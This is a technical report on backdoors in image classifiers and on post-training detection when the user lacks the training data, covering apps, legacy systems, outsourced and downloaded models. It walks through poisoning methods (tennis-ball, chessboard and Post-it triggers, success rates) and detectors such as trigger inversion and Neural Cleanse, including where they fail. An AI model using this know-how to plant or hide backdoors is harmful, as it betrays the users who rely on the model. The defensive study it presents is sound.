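# Using a classifier without access to its training data: old systems, phone apps and outsourced training

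## What it means to use a classifier without its training data

A classifier is a computer program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. A program that reads handwritten digits has ten classes, "0" to "9", while one that reads traffic signs in a car might have three. Most of the classifiers in this report are deep neural networks, which pass the input through many layers of simple arithmetic. The numbers used in that arithmetic, often millions of them, are called weights, and they determine which class the network assigns to each input.

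Programmers do not normally choose the weights. They collect a training set, a large body of examples that each carry the correct answer as a label, and run a procedure that adjusts the weights until the network's answers agree with the labels as closely as possible. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write this as

$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} L\big(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i\big)$$

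where $F_\Theta$ is the network with weights $\Theta$, $x_i$ is one of the $S$ examples, $z_i$ is its label, and the loss $L$ measures how far the network's answer lies from the label. The exact minimum is usually out of reach, so training settles for a good approximation.

The formula includes no check on whether a label is true, so a false label shifts the weights in the same way as a true one. Once training ends, the classifier needs only $\Theta^*$ to run, so the supplier (whoever trained, sold, published or packaged the model) can hand over the weights and keep the examples, or lose them. The user, who relies on the model but did not train it, then depends on a training set that he or she cannot examine.

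### How a few examples plant a backdoor

In *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set* (2020), Xiang, Miller and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University started with 900 training photographs of pets in six breeds. They pasted a tennis ball into 50 pictures of chihuahuas, labelled those pictures "Abyssinian" (a breed of cat), and added them to the set. The network trained on this mixture classified ordinary pet photographs about as well as an untampered one. But when they pasted the ball into chihuahua photographs from outside the training set, the network classified 84% of them as "Abyssinian".

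A hidden behaviour of this kind is a backdoor (some sources say "trojan"). The tennis ball is its trigger, the pattern that activates it. The backdoor makes the classifier mislabel images from the source class, Chihuahua, as the target class, Abyssinian.

The training procedure has worked normally. In this training set, a tennis ball beside a chihuahua is good evidence for "Abyssinian", and the weights come to reflect that much as they reflect the shape of an ear. The training examples affect how closely the learned pattern is tied to details such as position. The same researchers put a butterfly into pictures of deer and labelled them "horse". When the butterfly's position varied across the training images, a butterfly placed at random in a test image worked 98% of the time. When it was always in the bottom left corner during training, a test butterfly in exactly that corner worked on 99.7%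 of images. Moving it up by one row of pixels cut this to 47.8%, moving it right by one column cut it to 14.4%, and placing it at random cut it to 4.1%.

The trigger can also be invisible. In *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) laid a faint chessboard over whole pictures, brightening every second pixel by about half a percent of its range. They added 1,000 automobile images with this pattern, all labelled "truck", to 50,000 clean images in ten classes. The 25 classifiers trained this way labelled an average of 97.4% of automobile test images with the chessboard "truck". The attacker picks the source class but doesn't control it very precisely. Although the researchers had altered only automobile images, many of the classifiers also labelled large shares of images from other classes "truck" when the chessboard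 was added.

To do this, an attacker only has to get some examples into the training set, and doesn't need to know anything about the network or how the supplier trains it. Large training sets draw on many sources, so becoming one of them may not be hard.

### Why ordinary tests miss it

The usual way to judge a classifier is to run it on labelled examples held back from training and count the correct answers. On ordinary, trigger-free inputs, that share is the clean accuracy. The success of a backdoor needs a separate measure, the attack success rate. If $f(x)$ is the classifier's answer, $D$ a set of ordinary test examples with labels $y$, $D_s$ the test images from the source class, $t$ the target class and $B(x)$ the image $x$ with the trigger added, then

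$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y], \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x\in D_s}\mathbf{1}[f(B(x))=t]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ counts 1 when the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The first sum contains no image with a trigger and the second contains nothing else, so a network with enough capacity can score high on both. Experiments bear this out. The third row below comes from Gu and colleagues, who trained a sign reader to take a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when it carries a yellow square the size of a Post-it note.

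| Backdoor | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy with backdoor | Clean accuracy of an untampered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis ball, chihuahua to Abyssinian | 84.0% | 90.0% | 88.7% |
| Faint chessboard, automobile to truck | 97.4% | 91.2% | 91.5% |
| Yellow square, stop sign to speed limit | 90.3% | 89.3% | 90.0% |

The backdoored pet classifier even scores slightly higher than the clean one, but the gap is only about four of the 300 test images, too small to mean anything. In the traffic-sign case, the averages hide a drop in accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs, the target class. It fell from 88.3% to 82.9% when the trigger was a yellow square, and to 76.3% when it was a picture of a bomb. A class-by-class comparison might have raised suspicion, but it requires an untampered version of the same model, which the researchers had and a user does not. In the setting that Gu and colleagues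 describe, the user accepts the model if it reaches a minimum accuracy $a^*$ on the user's own held-out data, so an attacker who expects this test will build a model that passes it.

A larger test set doesn't help find a backdoor unless it happens to contain the trigger. This can happen if the trigger is an everyday object. Xiang and colleagues point out that someone could discover a face-recognition backdoor by accident when they put on a pair of glasses. The chance is close to nil if the trigger is a faint chessboard pattern.

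### The three moments at which a defender can act

The Penn State papers group defences by when they happen: before or during training, after training but before use, and during use (which the papers call "in-flight").

The training set is the natural place to look for an attack like the ones above because it contains the real images that were given the trigger and a false label. Finding them by eye is hopeless among 50,000 images when the trigger changes the brightness by half a percent. Defenders therefore train a network on the suspect data and examine how its inner layers respond to the images of each class. Automobiles labeled "truck" tend to form a cluster apart from the real trucks. The defender can then remove that cluster and train again.

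Even cleaning the training data does not guarantee that a classifier has no backdoor. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, notes that such cleaning works better when the attacker has altered a fairly large fraction of the data. It also cites a result that backdoors cannot be distinguished from natural features of the data without assumptions about the attack. The supplier may also be the attacker. Gu and colleagues consider a malicious trainer who can set the weights by hand, in which case a perfectly clean training set would be little evidence that the classifier has no backdoor.

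A user without the training set can't act at this first moment, because they have no data to cluster or remove, and they can't make the supplier do it either. Later, more detailed schemes limit such a user in much the same way. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) divides the life of a system into five stages (pre-training, training, post-training, deployment and inference), and whoever trains the model controls the first two. In NIST's grouping, the user can't clean the training data, but reconstructing the trigger and inspecting the model can both be done after training is finished.

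A defender without the training data can still look for backdoor triggers while the classifier is in use. Both of the 2020 papers say that nobody had yet published a method for doing this, but *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019), a review by three of the same people, describes one. It mixes each incoming image with a few clean ones and checks whether the classifier's answer stays suspiciously constant. *Test-Time Detection of Backdoor Triggers for Poisoned Deep Neural Networks* (2021) offered another method, which needs no access to the training set and also infers which class a doctored image really came from. Detection during use may expose the person trying to use the backdoor, but the defender learns nothing until someone presents the trigger, when the classifier is already at work.

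The user can still examine the model after training and before use, and decide not to rely on it. Looking for a backdoor in a finished model without seeing its training set is called post-training detection.

### What post-training detection takes for granted

In Xiang and colleagues' version, the defender has full access to the classifier, including its weights. The defender also has a clean sample set, a small collection of trustworthy labelled examples that covers every class. The defender doesn't know whether there was an attack or, if there was, what the trigger, source class and target class are.

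The authors grant that retraining on clean data would remove the backdoor, but they rule it out because the user will generally have too few clean samples or lack the computing power. This seems a fair description of most users, since someone with enough clean data and hardware to train a good classifier would have less reason to take one from a supplier.

The clean sample set that the user is assumed to have need not come from the training data. Xiang and colleagues imagine two databases of dog breeds, in which the supplier trains on database A and the user checks the model with database B. Only those who hold the training set can share it, but any correctly labelled pictures of the right breeds can serve as the clean sample set. A careful user needs some of these anyway to test the classifier. Even the labels are partly dispensable, because if the classifier is accurate on ordinary images,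 its own answers can be used instead.

It can also be small. In the chessboard experiments the defender used 100 images per class, against 5,000 per class in the training set. Xiang and colleagues, testing visible triggers such as the tennis ball, tried between 5 and 200 images per class on one of their attacks and found that clean and backdoored models separated clearly with more than 10. Below that, false alarms become likely. Their detector looks for a small pattern that pushes a whole group of images into another class, and when the group has only five members such a pattern is easy to find in an innocent model too. (On a set of celebrity faces, they managed with nine per class.)

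Dog breeds are an easy case because labelled pictures of dogs are plentiful. For a classifier of faults in one factory's machinery, there may be no database B, and the user would have to collect and label examples of every fault, including the rare ones. The examples must also come from somewhere the attacker could not reach. Miller and colleagues warn that when poisoned images are mixed into the original data, any portion held back for testing may contain them too. A test set supplied with the model is therefore a poor choice.

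These assumptions have lasted, with some variation. *Model X-ray* (2024) says that most post-training detectors require a small set of clean samples covering all classes. Its own method also requires such a set, but it needs no access to the model's weights, only to the label the model gives each input.

The user first wants to know whether the classifier has a backdoor. If it does, Xiang and colleagues advise discarding the classifier and getting another from a more trustworthy source. If no replacement exists, knowing the target class becomes valuable. A user who learns that the backdoor makes the classifier answer "truck" can distrust that answer and keep using the others.

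### Where the problem was first stated

The Penn State group credits earlier work, including a 2019 method called Neural Cleanse, with some of the first attempts to examine finished models. In papers from 2019 to 2021, the group added a description of the people who need such methods because they lack the training data. The 2019 review mentions a phone app shared among many users and "legacy national or industrial infrastructure". The first of the detection papers adds training that the user has outsourced to a third party. In the abstract of *Detecting scene-plausible perceptible backdoors in trained dnns* (2021), the journal article on visible triggers, the list is legacy and proprietary systems, cell-phone apps and outsourced training. The abstract also states that without the training set, the only information about the trigger is in the trained weights.

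Outsourcing does not fit this list neatly. In the arrangement that Gu and colleagues studied two years earlier, the user has a training set and wants someone else to do the computing. But the user does not have the set that the trainer actually used, which may contain additions.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, was working on the problem at the same time. It announced a programme on backdoors called TrojAI in February 2019 and called for proposals that May. Under the call, competitors could build their detectors from sample models already marked as clean or backdoored. Xiang and colleagues objected that a user in practice has no such samples, but both they and IARPA were concerned with people who use a classifier without its training data. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in the programme's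 final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, that TrojAI concentrated on finished models because many organisations get theirs from vendors and open repositories, or adapt existing ones, often having seen little or none of the original training data.

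## Why the data is missing in old systems, phone apps and outsourced training

A user can lack the training set because it no longer exists or because someone else is keeping it. If the data is gone, nobody can audit it, not even the supplier, a regulator or a court. If the supplier still has it, the user can offer to pay for access, ask for an independent audit or, in some places, rely on a legal duty to disclose.

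How users receive a classifier also affects what they can do with it. Some get the weights. Others get a packaged file that runs on their own machine but is hard to inspect. Others can only send inputs to someone else's server and read the outputs.

### Old systems

Xiang and colleagues mention "legacy" classifiers whose training data may be lost or inaccessible. *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about models built long ago. Both papers treat this as a possibility and name no actual system.

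A classifier can run without its training data or the people who built it, so both can be lost while it is still in use. Storing the data costs money, and the supplier has little reason to look at it again once the classifier works. A privacy rule or the supplier's own retention policy may require deletion after a few years. The engineers who know which version of the data went into the final model change jobs, and a small vendor may close.

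In 2016 Microsoft published MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about ten million photographs of some 100,000 people, taken from the web for training face-recognition systems. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2019 that Microsoft had taken the collection down. The company said it did so because the employee who ran the site had left. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) found in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* that models trained on the collection were still available after the withdrawal.

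Copies of MS-Celeb-1M also survived, so a determined user could probably find some of the data. But an unofficial copy is weak evidence about a particular classifier, because the user can't tell whether the copy matches what the supplier trained on. If an attacker added images to the supplier's version, a clean copy from elsewhere would lack the images the user needs to find.

Old models can stay in use for a long time even when the supplier is thriving. For *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026), Agyemang, Asante and colleagues collected the classifiers and other models that Apple builds into its operating systems. They found six files for filtering text messages on an iPhone X running iOS 16. Four were byte-for-byte identical to files that still ship with iOS 26.1. Nothing in the study suggests that Apple has lost their training data, but the longer a file goes unchanged, the more chances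 there are for its training records to be lost.

The owner of an old system usually has a working copy of the classifier, though perhaps in a format that current tools can't read. Many people could have tampered with it, including anyone who contributed to the original data, took part in the training, or has since had permission to replace the file. A bad model might affect only the staff of a single factory, or everyone who depends on a piece of national infrastructure.

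Unlike someone who has just bought a classifier, the owner of an old system may have an archive of real inputs from years of operation, such as photographs of machine parts. These could form the clean sample set that post-training detection needs. But the archive might also contain images that somebody used to trigger a backdoor, so its age doesn't guarantee that it is clean.

### Why suppliers withhold data that they still have

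Trade secrecy is the most obvious reason. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020), a study of the models inside phone apps, describes a commercial model as part of its owner's core intellectual property, the product of spending on staff, data and computing. A competitor who steals the model benefits from that spending. A competitor who obtained the training set could train a better model on it, so a supplier who guards the weights will usually guard the data at least as closely.

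Even a supplier with nothing to hide may withhold training data to protect people's privacy. Sun and colleagues found that reading identity cards and bank cards was among the most common functions of models in apps. Training those models required examples of such cards, and giving the examples to every customer would expose the people named on them.

Copyright can also keep a supplier from sharing training data. A supplier may have permission to train on a photographer's pictures but not to pass them on. One who took pictures from the web without asking may fear that publishing a list of them would invite lawsuits. Sharing the data also costs money, because somebody has to document, store and transfer a set of several million images, and a customer who asked only for a working classifier hasn't paid for that.

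These reasons are all common and mostly legitimate, so a refusal to share data is very little evidence of a backdoor, though a malicious supplier can give the same reasons. Some reasons leave more room for compromise than others. A supplier worried about competitors or privacy could let an auditor examine the data under a confidentiality agreement, but one who collected the pictures unlawfully would have reason to refuse the auditor too.

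### Phone apps

The person using an app may not know that it contains a classifier. In *LLMAID*, Liu, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) say that users and regulators cannot easily tell whether an app uses AI, or for what. An earlier keyword search of the code of 7,259,232 Android apps had identified 56,682 that used AI. Liu and colleagues instead had a language model interpret the names of an app's components, and in 3,819 Google Play apps from 2019 to 2023 they found more than twice as many AI apps as the keyword method did. They had looked for apps whose store descriptions suggested AI, so the ratio may not hold for apps in general, but the earlier count is probably too low.

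When the classifier runs on the phone, the app's package normally includes the model file, so several groups have downloaded apps in bulk, opened the packages and counted what was inside. *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) was the first large count. It covered the 500 most downloaded free apps in each of 33 Google Play categories and found 211 that used deep learning, up from 166 three months earlier. These were 1.3% of the apps but had 11.9% of the downloads. In 81% of them, the app's main function depended on deep learning, most often to beautify photographs.

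Sun and colleagues then examined 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores and found models in 1,468. This was an undercount, since their tool had missed 30 of 219 known cases in a test. *Smart at what cost?* (2021) reported that the number of apps with models rose from 236 to 377 between February 2020 and April 2021. *THEMIS* (2025) found models in 403 of 63,121 apps from Google Play categories where image recognition is likely.

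These researchers mostly wanted to know how easily someone could steal a model, so they recorded whether the developers had encrypted the files. A user who wants to look for a backdoor can use the same figures to see how often the weights are open to inspection.

| Study | Apps examined | Apps with deep learning or on-device models | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 16,500, Google Play, September 2018 | 211 | 23 of 120 models (19.2%) |
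| Sun and colleagues | 46,753, Google Play and two Chinese stores | 1,468 | 866 of 1,468 apps (59%) |
| *THEMIS* | 63,121, Google Play, vision-related categories | 403 | 21 of 1,366 models (1.5%) |

The three studies measured different things, so the widely varying figures in the last column aren't directly comparable. Xu and colleagues could extract models from only 71 of their 211 apps, so their sample leaves out the best-hidden models. (They also counted 39.2% of the 120 models as obfuscated, which means that the developer had removed meaningful names from the file. That figure includes all the encrypted models.) Sun and colleagues counted apps instead of models, and most of their apps came from Chinese stores, where encryption was far more common. On Google Play alone, 26% of their apps protected their models, compared with 66% in the largest Chinese store. *THEMIS* covers only Google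 Play and only models in Google's TFLite format. The table suggests that many models on Google Play are readable, but it doesn't show that developers gave up encryption.

Encrypted weights can sometimes be recovered, because the app has to decrypt a model before running it. Sun and colleagues ran the apps with encrypted models, searched the phone's memory for the decrypted copy, and found it for 66% of them. Ordinary users don't have the security skills to do this, and a company that has licensed the software may have agreed not to try.

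#### How far one model spreads

Many developers don't train the models in their apps. They can buy ready-made components for face recognition and similar functions from specialist firms such as SenseTime or Face++, and use them as what Sun and colleagues call a black box. These researchers computed a fingerprint of every encrypted model file to find models shared by unrelated apps. One model for liveness detection (deciding whether the camera is pointed at a live person or, say, a photograph) was in 81 apps. Only 22% of the encrypted models across all three stores were unique to one app, though the share on Google Play was 75%.

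Other developers start from free models. According to *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025), apps commonly use models from TensorFlow Hub, a public collection run by Google, because training a new one is expensive. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, examined hundreds of Google Play apps and found that many of the apps' models resembled one another and were adapted from models on the internet. They then attacked ten apps by finding the similar public model behind each and using it to create altered inputs that would fool the app. Although this attack differs from a backdoor, a defender could use the same resemblance to trace an app's model to the public model it was adapted from. Finding a backdoor in that public model would be a reason to check every app that uses a version of it.

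Someone who plants a backdoor in a popular component therefore doesn't need to attack the apps one by one. Half of the deep-learning apps in Xu and colleagues' sample had at least five million downloads. Wide sharing can also help defenders because, as Xiang and colleagues note, detecting a backdoor in one copy of an app may reveal an attack on all its users.

Phone makers' own models spread further still. Agyemang and colleagues found 320 model files on one simulated iPhone, for tasks that included filtering messages and recognising sounds. When they compared system software for different products, all 22 of the iPad's files in one format were identical to the iPhone's. They needed Apple's firmware images or a phone with its restrictions removed to collect the models, and could read learned parameters in 368 of the 1,137 files they collected. The phone's owner can't replace most of these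 models, because Apple stores them in a read-only part of the system that the phone checks for changes when it starts. That check can confirm that the files are the ones Apple shipped, but not what Apple, or anyone who supplied it with data, put into the training. The study does not cover the possibility of a bad model from Apple itself.

#### What the app's user, the developer and the store can each check

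An ordinary app user can try the classifier on their own pictures, but as the first section explained, such tests rarely reveal a backdoor. If the answers look wrong, the user can do little more than complain or delete the app. If the app sends its inputs to a server, even a skilled user has no model file to extract. Sun and colleagues identified 1,341 such apps, 182 of which also had a model on the phone. The remote models mostly handled speech and text, while face recognition and other security checks tended to run on the phone, where there is a file to examine.

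What the app's developer has access to depends on where the model came from. A developer who trained the model has the data, so this report doesn't cover that case. A developer who adapted a public model has the weights and the examples used to adapt it, but not the original training set. A developer who bought a component may have only an encrypted file and a licence. All of them can test the model at length before release and, unlike the app's user, can replace it.

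The app store has no training data, but it has all the apps. Once someone has identified a bad model, the store could find every app that contains it by computing the same kind of fingerprints as Sun and colleagues did. This would not work for apps that download their models after installation. Sun and colleagues found 109 apps that must do this, because they contained the software for running a model but no model.

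Someone could also alter a good model after its release. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on phone-based AI, describes how an attacker could take a traffic-sign classifier out of an app, implant a backdoor and put the app back together. The developer can catch this without training data by comparing the file with the original, but the comparison doesn't help if the original was already bad.

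### Outsourced training

Companies usually outsource training because of cost. Training a large network can take weeks on many processors, and a company that needs one classifier has little reason to buy them. It sends its examples to a cloud service or a specialist and gets back a set of weights.

Researchers usually credit *BadNets*, the 2017 paper by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, with first demonstrating what a dishonest trainer could do. Its backdoored sign reader, described in the first section, misread a physical sign as well as digitally edited pictures. The team stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign.

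Xiang and colleagues point out that an attacker may have compromised the firm that does the training. An honest firm could then deliver a backdoored model without knowing it, so its reputation gives a customer only limited assurance.

The customer here is better off than most people who lack the training set. It knows what it sent, even if it can't see what the trainer added. It can also hold back some of its examples, so that the trainer never sees them, and use those as a clean sample set from exactly the right domain. (This protects against the trainer only, not against an attacker who had already reached the customer's own collection.)

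The customer could pay a second firm to train a network on the same examples, then compare the two networks class by class. If the second firm is honest, the customer gets an untampered model, which most users lack, and the comparison could expose a drop in accuracy like the one on speed-limit signs in the *BadNets* experiment. But even two honestly trained networks differ a little by chance, so the customer would need to know how large a gap is normal. Paying for training twice also removes much of the saving from outsourcing.

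A backdoor planted this way reaches everyone who uses the customer's product, whether that is a few employees or every driver of a particular car model.

### Models bought without data rights

Many organisations never had the training set for the model they use. Li and colleagues describe a company or government that buys a finished model without the "data rights" needed to see its training data. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) gives the similar example of a government agency buying a pre-trained system.

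When training is outsourced, the vendor normally still has the data, and the contract determines what the buyer can see. It may give the buyer the weights, or only a product whose weights the buyer can't inspect. The best time for the buyer to ask for more access is before signing, when the vendor still wants the sale. Afterwards the vendor has no obvious reason to agree, unless the law requires it.

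Even a cooperative vendor may not know enough about its training data. Li and colleagues warn of insecure supply chains for training data, and a vendor who bought images from several other firms can report only what those firms disclosed. The vendor's assurance that its data is clean is then only as reliable as the checks made earlier in the supply chain. One vendor may also sell the same model to many agencies or companies, none of which can see that the others have it.

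### Models downloaded from public repositories

Someone who downloads a model from a public repository typically gets the complete weights immediately and for free, and can examine or alter them without asking permission. But there may be no contract, and the person who uploaded the model may be hard to identify or may never answer questions about the data. Many organisations get their language models this way.

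Users often fine-tune such a model, training it further on their own examples. Yang and colleagues mention a small company whose business is to fine-tune a large pre-trained model, which may have a backdoor, for a customer. The company knows its own examples well, but the model's weights were first shaped by other data, and the company's customers are one step further from that original data.

Further training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues took their backdoored network, which recognised American traffic signs, and retrained it to recognise Swedish ones. The retrained network's accuracy fell by 25% on average when the trigger was present. This could happen even if the person retraining the network was honest and used only clean Swedish signs.

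Some repositories also run the models on their own computers. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) reports more than 930,000 public AI apps on Hugging Face, the best-known of these sites. People use them through a web page or a programming interface, without downloading anything. They may see only the model's answers, even if the same model is available for download. Downloading the model is worthwhile when possible, because many of the checks for backdoors need the weights.

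### What each user can inspect, query, change and demand

The table describes each user's usual position. Contracts and technical skill can improve that position, as with the researchers who recovered encrypted models from a phone's memory.

| Setting | Inspect | Query | Change | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, data gone | Weights, if current tools can read the file | Freely | Retrain or replace, if the owner has the means | Old records at most; nobody can supply the data |
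| Phone app, person using it | Usually nothing | By hand, through the app | Only delete the app | Little beyond a complaint to the developer or store |
| Phone app, developer with a bought component | Often only an encrypted file | Freely, within the licence | Switch to another component | Whatever the licence provides |
| Phone app, store | Files in the package, unless encrypted | Possible, but laborious across many apps | Remove the app | Information from the developer, as a condition of sale |
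| Outsourced training | Weights, and the data that the customer sent | Freely | Retrain, at a cost | Training records, if the contract provides for them |
| Model bought without data rights | Weights or a sealed product, depending on the contract | Freely or within agreed limits | Depends on the contract | Most before signing |
| Model downloaded from a repository | Full weights | Freely | Freely, within the licence | Usually nothing that the uploader must answer |
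| Model hosted on someone else's server | Nothing beyond published information | Within the host's limits | Nothing | Whatever the terms of service provide |

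## Searching the model for a hidden trigger

Trigger inversion computes, from the model itself, an input pattern that would act as a trigger. The user holds the weights fixed and adjusts a pattern until adding it to images produces a chosen wrong answer. This reverses training, which adjusts the weights to get the right answers on fixed images. The method needs the weights, because each adjustment depends on how every pixel affects the output, and a clean sample set on which to try the patterns.

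A pattern that changes the classifier's answer is evidence of a hidden trigger only if it alters the pictures very little, because large enough alterations can push almost any classifier into almost any answer.

### Why a backdoor makes one change unusually small

In their paper on invisible triggers, Xiang and colleagues start from the known fact that a tiny change made to fit one photograph is often enough to make an untampered network misclassify it, while a single change that works on every photograph of a class must be much larger. A backdoored network is an exception, because the attacker has trained it so that one small pattern makes it classify most automobiles as trucks.

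Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, put this as an inequality. Let $T$ be a trigger that sends images of class $s$ to class $t$, and let $\delta_{s\to t}$ be the size of the smallest change that does so. Then

$$\delta_{s\to t} \le |T|$$

because the trigger is itself one of the changes that work. That much is nearly true by definition. The method also needs pairs of classes without a backdoor to require a much larger change, and this is an empirical bet that some classifiers break.

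Xiang and colleagues turn the idea into a search problem, which the user solves separately for every ordered pair of classes. With $K$ classes there are $K(K-1)$ pairs, so a ten-class model has 90 ("automobile to truck" and "truck to automobile" count separately). For source class $s$ and target class $t$, the problem is

$$\min_{v}\; d(v) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x\in D_s}\mathbf{1}\big[f([x+v]_c)=t\big]\;\ge\;\pi$$

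Here $D_s$ contains the user's clean images of class $s$, and $v$ is a single change added to all of them. The brackets $[\cdot]_c$ clip each pixel to its permitted brightness range. The size $d(v)$ is usually the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The fraction of these images that the classifier must assign to class $t$ for $v$ to count as a working trigger is $\pi$, for example 0.8.

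### The search, step by step

No standard method solves this problem directly. The fraction in the constraint goes up in jumps, one image at a time, so a very small adjustment to $v$ usually leaves it unchanged and gives no hint about which way to go. The researchers replace the count with something smooth, the average probability that the network assigns to class $t$:

$$J_{st}(v) = -\frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x\in D_s} p\big(t \mid [x+v]_c\big)$$

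Making $J_{st}$ smaller makes the network more inclined to answer $t$. The search then runs as follows.

1. Start with $v=0$ and compute $\rho$, the share of class $s$ images that the classifier already labels $t$.
2. Stop if $\rho$ has reached $\pi$.
3. Otherwise, compute the gradient $\nabla J_{st}(v)$, which gives the effect of each pixel on the average probability, and take a small step against it: $v \leftarrow v - \delta\,\nabla J_{st}(v)$.
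4. Add the new $v$ to the images, classify them again, update $\rho$ and go back to step 2.

The loop does not penalise a large $v$. The change starts at zero, tends to grow with each step, and stops growing once it works. The result is therefore not quite the smallest possible change, but the comparison only needs the search to stop much earlier for backdoored pairs than for the others. If the step size $\delta$ is too large, the search overshoots the target and inflates the result, and if it is very small, the search takes a long time. A cap on the size of $v$ ends unsuccessful searches.

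Most of the other choices made little difference. The researchers tried one version of $J_{st}$ that ignores images that have already moved and another that leaves out images the classifier originally got wrong, and detection rates hardly changed. When they varied $\pi$ from 0.4 to 0.9, detection stayed at 80% or higher on the backdoors they used for this check.

The search also produces a picture of the suspected trigger. For the faint chessboard from the first section, the recovered pattern was recognisable as a chessboard when magnified 30 times. For a trigger that altered four scattered pixels, the recovered pattern in the example shown was concentrated around just one of them. Inversion finds the changes that most easily alter the network's output, which may be only part of the attacker's trigger.

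This can help the defender. The researchers trained 25 classifiers with a chessboard six times as strong as necessary, with an L2 norm of 1.2. Innocent pairs needed changes of about 1.24 on average, so the true trigger was about as large as the innocent changes, and the inequality above would not have separated them. But the search found a weaker chessboard, with a norm of about 0.10, that worked just as well, and the detector identified all 25 classifiers.

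### Deciding whether the smallest change is small enough

After the search, the user has one size for each pair of classes. One of these 90 sizes has to be the smallest, so the user needs a way to tell whether it is smaller than chance would explain.

Xiang and colleagues take the reciprocal of each size, $r_{st}=1/d(v_{st})$, so that suspiciously small changes become large numbers. They then fit a Gamma distribution, which covers the positive numbers and has a long right tail, to describe how the reciprocals are distributed when there is no backdoor.

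The difficulty is choosing which reciprocals to fit. If there is a backdoor with one target class, as many as $K-1$ pairs may lead into it, and including them would make the backdoor look normal. The method therefore sets aside the $K-1$ largest reciprocals and fits the curve to the remaining $(K-1)^2$. But in a clean model the largest values are innocent too, and a curve fitted as though they didn't exist would have too thin a tail and raise false alarms. To allow for this, the method fits the distribution on the condition that it sees only values below a cut-off. If $r_{\min}$ is the smallest of the values set aside, $g$ the density of the Gamma distribution and $G$ its cumulative form, the fit chooses the parameters that maximise

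$$\prod_{i=1}^{(K-1)^2}\frac{g(r_i)}{G(r_{\min})}$$

The same parameters then describe the whole curve, including the part above the cut-off. The final step asks how likely it is that the largest of $K(K-1)$ innocent values would be at least as large as the largest one observed, $r_{\max}$:

$$p = 1 - G(r_{\max})^{K(K-1)}$$

If $p$ falls below a threshold, usually 0.05, the user concludes that the classifier has a backdoor, and the pair that produced $r_{\max}$ gives the suspected source and target classes.

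A model with ten classes gives 90 reciprocals, of which 81 go into the fit and nine stay out. Suppose that the largest lies at $G(r_{\max})=0.999$, so that only one in a thousand values not caused by a trigger would exceed it. The chance that at least one of 90 such values would be that large is $p = 1-0.999^{90}\approx 0.086$, which is too high to raise an alarm. At $G(r_{\max})=0.9999$, $p\approx 0.009$, which is low enough to raise one. With more classes, the largest value has to be more extreme to raise an alarm. A well-known German traffic-sign dataset has 43 classes and therefore 1,806 pairs, so the same 0.9999 gives $p\approx 0.17$, which is too high.

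When the researchers fitted an ordinary curve to all 90 reciprocals instead of setting aside the top values, the detection rate on three groups of backdoored classifiers fell from 92–100% to 44–52%.

The test also needs plenty of innocent pairs and only one target class. A classifier with two classes, say "faulty" and "sound", has only two pairs, and setting one aside leaves a single value to fit a curve with two parameters. With five classes the method sets aside four values, but two backdoors with different targets could affect up to eight pairs, and the rest would be included in the fit meant for innocent pairs. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (2022) reports a trial on ten five-class problems in which an outlier test of this kind detected an attack in all ten models with one backdoor but in none of the ten with two. The paper's own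 method scores each class against a fixed threshold instead of against the other classes. It still misses some backdoors, mainly because inversion doesn't always recover the key features of the trigger.

### How Neural Cleanse differs

The detector of Xiang and colleagues, called the pairwise detector from here on, looks for a faint change that may cover the whole image. Neural Cleanse, which came out a year earlier, looks for a small patch that covers part of it. Wang and colleagues describe an image with a trigger as

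$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

where $i$ and $j$ give the position of a pixel and $c$ is the colour channel. The pattern $\Delta$ contains the new colours, and the mask $m$ sets how much of them shows. A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel as it was and 1 replaces it completely. For each possible target class $t$, the method looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

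$$-\frac{1}{|D\setminus D_t|}\sum_{x\in D\setminus D_t} p(t\mid x') \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i,j} m_{i,j}$$

The sum runs over clean images from every class except $t$, so the method needs one search per class instead of one per pair of classes. The second term keeps the patch small, and the user has to choose its weight $\lambda$. The patch never works if $\lambda$ is too large, and the search tends to return a large patch unrelated to the real trigger if $\lambda$ is too small.

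The outlier rule takes the median of the $K$ mask sizes and measures how far each size lies from it, in units based on the median absolute deviation (the median of those distances). It treats a class as the target of a backdoor if the class's mask is more than two units below the median.

Neural Cleanse pools all the other classes, which assumes that the trigger works on images from any of them. An attacker has reasons to limit the trigger to certain classes instead. Using every class as a source means adding more doctored images to the training set, and an object that looks natural in one kind of picture may look absurd in another. Wang and colleagues recognised this possibility and proposed a separate remedy for it.

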